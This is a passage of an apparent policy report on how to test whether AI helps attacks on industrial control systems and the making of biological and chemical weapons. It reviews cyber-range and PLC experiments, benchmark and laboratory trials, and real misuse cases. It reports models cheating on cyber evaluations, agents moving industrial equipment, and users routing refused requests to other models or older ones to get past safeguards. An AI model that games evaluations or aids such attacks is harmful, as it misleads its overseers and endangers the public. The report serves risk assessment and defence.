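| Pushed the process into an abnormal state | 115 |
| Sustained the harmful goal | 75 |

Counting every relevant change to a PLC as a successful attack would have given 137 successes rather than 75. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15 of theirs.

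Unfamiliar communication protocols stopped many runs early. The agents almost always read data from two of the PLCs but did so in only 24 of 120 runs on the other two. Utilities should not rely on this obstacle, because the agents changed the process in all 60 runs on a software PLC with one common protocol. More detailed readings from the process raised the number of successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs. A utility that lets the same login view live data and change settings may therefore make an attack easier.

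The agents started with a connection to the PLC, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The researchers also set up the PLCs to accept changes. They did not test how operators would respond or whether equipment would break.

### Models on cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of the attack on two cyber ranges, where a model starts with access to a network and has to work through it alone. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology (OT).

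In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack OT. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

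As of late November, AISI had not announced a newer result for Cooling Tower. Three successes in 10 attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since May, so the current rate is probably higher.

The conditions of these tests bias the scores in both directions. The ranges are easier than a real network because they have no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in path to the goal. But each attempt stops at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and AISI found that performance was still improving at that limit. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check that a success came from an attack rather than a shortcut.

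Tests on other ranges suggest that a model's first break-in is a poor guide to how far it will get. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that built 1,148 simulated networks, in which attackers have to use each captured machine to reach the next. Frontier agents were much better at the early break-ins than at getting through several parts of a network. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents performed inconsistently from run to run and set off honeypots, decoy machines that alert defenders.

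The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested frontier models in a setting closer to a working plant, an isolated mock factory in Virginia with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack goals the firm set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

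InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models received the network's boundaries and general directions but no engineering documents. A person had to approve every break-in and physical action, and may have stopped mistakes that would have ended a real attack. Firewalls and separation between networks slowed the models, and a local setting on one motor blocked a remote start, but the models often found another route. The findings are preliminary, and the headline result doesn't give a success rate because it counts goals rather than attempts.

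### When attackers can try again

A success rate per attempt understates the danger if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the first section's example, a 5 per cent success rate per attempt gave about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. At the same 5 per cent rate, a tester who made ten attempts would still see no successes about 60 per cent of the time.

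Attempts on a cyber range are cheap to run. A 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 20 runs would cost about $1,700. Twenty runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which doesn't get as far, would cost about $24.

The formula fails when attempts succeed or fail for the same reason. This happened in the PLC experiment, which tested 80 combinations of model, PLC and process three times each. If every run had had the same 31 per cent chance of success, about 26 combinations would have failed all three times and two or three would have succeeded all three times. Instead, 42 failed every time and 12 succeeded every time. Some models could handle a particular target and others could not, so trying again helped less than the formula implies.

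An average of 5 per cent could therefore mean that every utility is vulnerable to 5 per cent of attempts, or that one utility in 20 is vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none. In the first case, an attacker who makes 20 attempts on one utility will probably get in at least once. In the second, the chance is only 5 per cent. An attacker who tries 20 different utilities, chosen at random, has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one in either case. Testers should use several different simulated utilities and report the results for each, so that readers can distinguish the two cases.

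Attempts also depend on one another because a failed attack can alert defenders. If each failure has a 30 per cent chance of leading the utility to shut the attacker out permanently, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64 to about 15 per cent. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the best three produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, and the best American open-weight model (one anyone can download) did so in 5.2 per cent. Twenty plans from that open-weight model would include at least one workable plan about 66 per cent of the time, but a beginner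 might not recognise it. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and did not carry out the plans on real infrastructure. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which runs a simulated water treatment plant for CISA, worked with Anthropic on a test that bears on how much AI speeds up experts. In summer 2025, PNNL researchers built an agent called ALOHA around Claude Sonnet 4. A user describes a known attack in plain English, and ALOHA rebuilds it and runs it against an offline copy of the target. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), ALOHA took three hours on an attack of more than 100 steps, work that would typically have taken weeks. If "weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, that is a 40-fold speed-up.

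That comparison relies on PNNL's estimate, not on timing experts who worked without AI. The researchers had also prepared some of ALOHA's tools, and it worked from a description of the attack instead of inventing its own. ALOHA did show some independence. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when a prepared tool failed, Claude switched to another known method and reached the same goal. Newer models would probably do better.

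Preparation is also only part of an attack. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a PNNL researcher said that a person had taken 20 to 30 days to rebuild the attacks in one criminal gang's leaked manual, and that ALOHA could do it in about an hour. Suppose a gang spends 20 days preparing an attack and another ten waiting for an employee to fall for a fake email. Cutting the preparation to an hour would make that stage hundreds of times faster, but the whole attack only about three times as fast.

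In a harder task, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one PLC so that it worked on another PLC model from the same manufacturer. They still had to give Claude significant guidance, and they accidentally destroyed hardware along the way, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). A gang that only wanted to threaten a utility could make the same mistake on working equipment.

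No published trial appears to have compared beginners attacking an industrial system with and without AI. The 60-team blackout test described in the section on threats would make that comparison, but for now the closest evidence comes from a real crime.

### What attackers have done with AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT) and asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude identified one server as a possible route to the water system and an important target, then tried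 many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

Claude found this route within hours of the attacker entering the office network, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin from the water sector's information-sharing body. The case suggests AI can supply some of the knowledge a beginner lacks. But there is no comparison group, and the attacker might have noticed the server without AI, though probably later.

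In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens PLCs in the United States. Unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study these controllers and prepare attacks on them, as Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026).

Two alerts followed in November. In one, on November 13, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to automate much of an intrusion. Attackers had used it since at least August against energy companies and many other kinds of organisation. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI said the program lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

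On November 30 CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give a number, MeriTalk reports. CISA said attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but the tools let them work faster and attack more organisations.

In the six months to October 2026, attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, according to Help Net Security.

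### Did the ranges predict this?

Tests on the ranges gave some useful warnings. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and by the autumn criminals were using AI agents to get through office networks in hours. *AgentCyberRange* found in June that agents set off decoys. The Vanguard USA reported that Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents in October and November. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that such tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed.

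But the Monterrey attack happened before any model had completed The Last Ones. A person was directing Claude and could decide what to do next, so a test of the model alone would have underestimated what they could do together. The strongest model's score was also a poor predictor of which model criminals would choose. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse. AISI found that another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models for cyberattacks.

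It is harder to say whether the ranges overstate the physical danger. Models have moved equipment in a laboratory, but there is no public case of AI causing a physical disruption at a utility. Real defences may have stopped such attacks, or criminals may find it easier to make money from stolen data. Investigators may also have missed AI's part in some disruptions.

A testbed could make cyber range results easier to check against real attacks. Engineers could run the tools named in CISA's alert against a simulated utility with ordinary defences, then publish a prediction of how often real intruders will reach the control network. CISA would have to publish how often intruders did reach it so that others could check the prediction.

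### Attack and defence

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents that can attack. ALOHA is meant for defense. It attacks a copy of the system, defenders strengthen the system, and ALOHA attacks again to test the changes. AISI used frontier models to look for faulty settings in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks.

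A utility may find it harder to act on such discoveries, because it can update office software overnight but may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a PLC. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that during an attack, an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. By then, the fastest model in Booz Allen's factory would have been in the control zone for more than 40 minutes. Roth recommends removing every connection and feature that staff don't need, so that attackers have less to reach.

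AI companies can give defenders early access to a model, but this head start may be short. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. That month Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A utility that shuts down for maintenance once a year could have no chance to install fixes before the head start ends.

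A testbed can measure both effects by giving AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither. In this invented example, an attack succeeds if it cuts off the water supply for an hour:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 25% |

Giving defenders AI halves the attackers' success rate, whether or not the attackers have AI too. But if both sides adopt it, attacks succeed 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when neither side has it. If only the attackers have AI, as when a small utility cannot afford the defensive tools, the rate is 50 per cent. Testers would need about 1,100 runs under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 20 and 25 per cent. They could do that many with AI agents on many copies of an emulated network, but not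 with human teams.

The test should also include days without an attack. A defensive agent that disconnects a pump at every suspicious message might stop every intruder but interrupt the water supply more often than the intruders would. Testers can also strengthen the defences one at a time until the attacks fail, much as Stormbreaker's testers make tasks harder until an agent fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest several defences, such as separating access to live data from permission to change settings, but have not yet tested them. An agency could test them by repeating the 240 runs with each defence in place.

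## Testing whether AI helps make biological weapons

Testers study whether AI makes a biological attack easier by using questions, computer exercises and harmless stand-ins for parts of the task, because staging a real attack would be unsafe. The Energy Department and DHS have good reasons to take part, although neither is a health agency. Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory, has biologists with security clearances and a facility built to contain dangerous organisms. DHS set up a high-containment laboratory in Maryland after the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Both departments would also face the consequences of an attack, since DHS would coordinate much of the emergency response and energy companies would have to keep the power on with many of their staff ill.

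Testers often need classified knowledge to judge answers about biological weapons, as they do for nuclear ones. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) makes this point and advises the Energy Department to define the dangerous abilities first, set a measurable threshold for each, run the tests, and then apply safeguards chosen in advance. It also advises against confirming in a laboratory that a model could help cause a pandemic. Testers could use a harmless organism instead.

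There are five main kinds of test. They generally become more realistic, slower and more expensive from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Test | Who does the task | What testers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model alone | Its answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Experts questioning the model | Whether they obtain dangerous help |
| Agent task | The model with biological software | Designs on a computer |
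| Paper trial | People with and without AI | Written answers or plans |
| Laboratory trial | People with and without AI | Physical results |

### Question sets and the Biothreat Benchmark

Testers can run a question set on a new model within hours. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could ask it the right questions or carry out its advice. Low scores used to be more informative, because a model that knew less than experts probably couldn't help them much, provided that the testers had tried hard to draw out its best answers and it wasn't hiding its ability. Models now beat experts on most of these question sets, so testers can rarely use them to rule out danger.

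The Biothreat Benchmark ties each question to a step in an attack with bacteria. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that earlier question sets were spread too widely. A model that answered only a quarter of the questions could look safe, even if those answers together explained how to do one crucial task. Earlier sets also gave little coverage to attackers with limited training, or to practical problems such as avoiding the police.

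Ten experts helped the researchers divide an attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people without a biology background then wrote 2,991 questions an attacker might ask along the way. The researchers removed those that were unclear, repetitive, easy to answer without AI or about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They show the full task list only to vetted users, because it could serve as a plan for an attack.

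The next step was to produce the prompts to put to a model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathered more than 7,000 candidates by writing new ones, red-teaming and searching existing benchmarks. They cut these to 1,010 by removing duplicates, low-quality prompts and any that an ordinary internet search could answer easily.

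Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried these on an open-source model that they did not name. They took steps to reduce refusals, and the model refused only about 8 per cent of the prompts. Fifteen experts then scored the answers from 0 to 10 on several scales. The researchers used two thresholds, a cautious one at 6 and a more lenient one at 8:

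| Measure | Answers scoring 6 or more | Answers scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard to the public | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model received an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold and A− at the lenient one, and the researchers judged its risk to be relatively low. These grades may understate the risk, because an attacker can use the one answer in ten that is accurate, complete and hazardous and ignore the rest. But an answer that scores 6 can still contain a serious error or leave out several steps, and either could cause a beginner to fail.

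Nobody tried to use the answers, so the benchmark's measure of uplift rests on expert opinion and on the earlier check that a search engine was a poor substitute. No answer key exists online for a model to learn from, which is an advantage. But experts have to grade every new model by hand, and each of the 15 experts received roughly 200 to 400 answers.

### Expert red-teaming

A red team of biologists can question a model freely and follow up whatever looks promising. It may find a danger that a fixed list of questions would miss, such as a series of innocent-looking answers that add up to a dangerous plan. A success shows that the model can help experts who know what to ask and can spot its mistakes, but they might not need that help, and a beginner might not be able to get it.

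A team that finds nothing may have run out of time or ideas, so its report should give the number of people, the hours they worked and whether the model's safeguards were on. Ackerman and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody who develops biological benchmarks has planned a biological attack. Benchmark developers therefore have to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of something else.

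The findings can be dangerous. A report that listed a model's most harmful answers would show an attacker which model to use and what to ask, so Hanke and colleagues advise agencies to keep such details secret. But secrecy also makes government testing hard to judge. For example, the results of the White House's voluntary reviews can stay secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them covered biology.

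### Agents with biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that work with DNA or protein sequences. Drug researchers use them to predict how a change to a protein will affect it and to propose new proteins. Running them used to take specialist skills, but AI agents can increasingly do some of this design work on their own, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. People with less training can therefore use the tools, and experts can try many more designs. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. An agency that tested a chatbot and a design tool separately would miss what they can do together.

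*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents hazardous design tasks in eight risk categories and measures how much design tools add to what the agents can do. It scores the designs against measurements that other laboratories have already made, so nobody has to produce anything dangerous. This method is inexpensive, but it works only for changes that someone has already measured. It can't score completely new designs, which might worry an agency most.

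*ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends that tasks follow the steps towards causing harm, and that testers specify exactly which humans they compare the agent with. An average score can be misleading when an attacker has to complete every step. Suppose there are five steps, and an agent succeeds at four of them 90 per cent of the time but at the fifth only 5 per cent. Its average is 73 per cent, but its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent if the steps are independent. If a trained person did the fifth step and always succeeded, the chance would rise to about 66 per cent. Testers should therefore report each step separately.

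A high score on these tasks shows that an agent can produce a promising design on a computer, but someone would still have to make what it designed. A low score may only mean that the agent couldn't operate the software, as happened with some of the grid agents.

### Controlled trials on paper

In a paper trial, researchers randomly decide who gets AI, then compare how well people with and without it answer questions or write a plan, which shows how much real users gain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial with eight sets of biology tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had done four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

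The models often did better alone than when a novice used them. A trial of novices can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model.

AI may also help people who already have a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that measures both kinds of help. One group writes a plan with AI from the start, while another writes one without AI on the first day and uses AI to improve it on the second. People often improve a plan just by returning to it, so testers also need a group that revises its plan on the second day without AI.

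A high score in a paper trial shows that people with AI write better answers or plans, but not that they could carry out those plans. A plan with 13 correct steps and one critical mistake can earn a high mark and still fail. If the trial had enough participants to detect a difference, a low score is more reassuring than a low score on a question set, because people actually tried to use the model.

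### Controlled trials in a laboratory

National laboratories can run hands-on trials with their own staff. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They asked the participants to do a routine genetic-engineering task with a common laboratory bacterium, giving some an AI model and the rest only the internet. The pilot had about ten participants, enough to test the method but too few to determine whether AI helped.

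The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

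The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a description of each goal, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

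Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 better, so these models probably did not raise success by 10 points or more. But a small rise can matter when few people succeed, because going from 5 to 10 per cent would double the number of would-be attackers who succeed.

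AI appeared to help more with individual steps:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

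The trial left out several difficult parts of a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so even a high success rate would not have shown that beginners could make a weapon. No trained biologists took part, so an agency can learn little from the low rate about how much AI helps them. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

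### How many people a trial needs

The trial had too few people to answer its main question because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. But the internet group's actual success rate was 6.6 per cent, which left them only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent.

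Testers can estimate the number of people they need in each group with this formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from asking for 80 per cent power. To detect a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 137. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 141, so testers should plan for about 140 people in each group and 280 in total. The number depends heavily on the expected rates:

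| Success without AI | Success with AI | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
| 12% | 27% | About 110 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |

The second row shows what experts and skilled forecasters predicted for the Active Site trial. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. A larger pilot could have revealed the low success rate in advance. Testers can also learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one gets as well as whether they finish.

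*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans, and compares those who used Beam with those who used the Chinese model Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That doesn't follow, because a comparison between two models cannot by itself show that neither helps, and 20 people are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. In a pass-or-fail trial with ten people in each group, if nobody in the comparison group succeeded, at least five of the ten people with AI would have to succeed for the result to be significant. If AI gave each of them a 15 per cent chance of success, five or more would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time.

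Finding people who can organise a larger trial is harder than funding one. According to METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's organisers, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology question sets. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of 280 people would cost about $3.5 million, but it would probably cost less because most of the costs are fixed. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

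METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using question sets for the models released in between. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, but not if anyone has been able to download the model's weights for months.

### Why the results disagree

In question sets and paper trials, AI beats experts or lets novices beat them, but in the laboratory it made little measurable difference. One explanation is that the written tests exaggerate the danger. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn manual skills by watching someone. The AI group's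 trust in the models also fell during the trial.

The other explanation is that the laboratory trial underestimates the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in AI use, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker could practise for months. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that heavier use alone would not have changed the result.

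The laboratory trial is the better evidence for novices using mid-2025 models, because it tested what an attacker would have to do. It is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that the company can no longer say this of its current models. For that reason, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stricter limits on biological questions.

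Even a large effect in a trial would not imply an equally large increase in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker would still have to want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid being caught.

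### What people have tried to do with AI

An AI company can also see what people ask its models to do. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which practicing scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company does not assert that any of them meant harm, and much of the work could equally have led to vaccines or medicines.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case, the safeguards on the stronger models blocked a researcher's requests, so the researcher spent weeks using older, weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mainly clerical help. In a third, Claude Opus 5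 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The other two cases involved toxins, and Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company sees only its own platform and chose which cases to publish, so the published cases are weak evidence of how common such work is. They also don't measure uplift, since nobody knows how far the scientists would have got without Claude.

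The cases suggest changes to the tests. The people Anthropic found were trained scientists, while the largest laboratory trial recruited beginners. An agency could repeat that trial with biologists, giving them a harmless task that is outside their specialty and that they have never done. Some of these users also switched models when one refused, so testing a single model with its safeguards on would underestimate the help they could get. Testers could give participants several models, including one with downloadable weights, and record which ones provided the help that mattered.

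## Testing whether AI helps make chemical weapons

A chemical weapon harms only the people its contents reach, while an infection can pass from person to person. An attacker therefore has to make and release a large amount of a chemical to hurt many people. This is the main reason the illustrative ranking in the section on threats put the damage from a chemical attack a thousand times below that from an epidemic. Testers should also consider how much of a toxic substance a model helps someone make, because help making a trace is far less dangerous than help making a drumful.

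In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had money, trained chemists and its own production plant, but it still struggled to produce and release the agent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by an expert group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that making warfare agents has required long practical experience of fixing failed reactions and scaling them up, as well as specialised equipment and precursors, the chemicals that react to form the agent. AI might replace some of that experience, but it cannot supply controlled precursors.

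An attacker may not need to make a chemical weapon, because industrial sites already hold large stocks of toxic chemicals. In 1984 an accidental leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A testing programme for chemical risk therefore has to cover attacks on chemical plants as well as the making of weapons.

### The 2022 toxic-molecule experiment

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons began when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, had to prepare a conference presentation on how others might misuse its technology. Its researchers changed the goal of a model that normally proposes promising medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. The model produced its results in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). They included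 tens of thousands of molecules that the software predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) is a short commentary reporting the result. Fabio Urbina, who works for the company, told Scientific American that the process was no different from its ordinary search for drugs. The experiment's most important finding for a tester is that someone who already had the software needed very little extra work to misuse it. King's College London, where one of the researchers works, called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

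The experiment covered only design. The toxicity figures were predictions, and nobody made the molecules to check them. A molecule predicted to be deadly may be harmless, fall apart in air or be impossible to make. Checking is also slow. If a skilled laboratory needed two weeks to make and test each candidate, 100 candidates would take nearly four years.

Chris von Csefalvay objected within weeks that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more (von Csefalvay, 2022, *A different shade of grey*). The objection is strong for small groups, which would already find a known agent hard to make. It is weaker for a government with its own chemists, which might want a substance that is missing from international control lists. The OPCW's experts take that possibility seriously and recommend that the organisation explore AI tools for finding gaps in those lists first.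 An agency worried about small groups should spend its money on testing whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, and test molecule design only when assessing risks from states.

### The Homeland Security report of 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required DHS to assess how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on June 21, according to MeriTalk.

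The report focuses on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that information on both is fairly easy to find on the open internet, where AI models can index it, while nuclear research is often on closed networks. A model that only repeats this public information therefore gives an attacker little extra help.

Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) says the office found that AI could lower the barriers to entry, and that weaknesses in existing chemical and biological security rules could add to the danger. Getting into a laboratory was still a hurdle, but the office worried that attackers could develop parts of a weapon unnoticed by using cloud laboratories, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, according to Defense One. Digital Policy Alert notes that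 the office also found AI developers were already testing and red-teaming their own models, though their approaches varied. Two companies could therefore both report a low chemical risk after running quite different tests.

The recommendations, none of which was enforceable, covered how companies release models, how laboratories protect sensitive data, and how agencies classify information. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office also proposed a responsible official at laboratories and a "safe harbour" that would let people report problems to the government without fear of prosecution. This protection matters to any outside red team that gets dangerous chemical advice out of a model and has to report it.

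Callahan later argued against closing the office in an article for The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, but the office closed in 2026. Painter explains that an earlier law had allowed DHS to move only some of its functions. Coyle argues that Congress now needs to rewrite the underlying statute and say what it expects from the work that remains. Until Congress does, it is hard to say who in DHS should follow up the 2024 recommendations, though the new coordinator is the obvious person to ask.

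### What the OPCW can do

The OPCW, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, had a 15-member AI group that worked through 2025. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to certification standards. The group recommends that staff keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check. It also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, and exercises to explore how people might use automated laboratories in practice.

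For companies, the OPCW group discusses identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and "red-flag" tests of a model before release. Researchers first proposed these tests for biological models, and the group suggests only that similar tests may suit chemistry.

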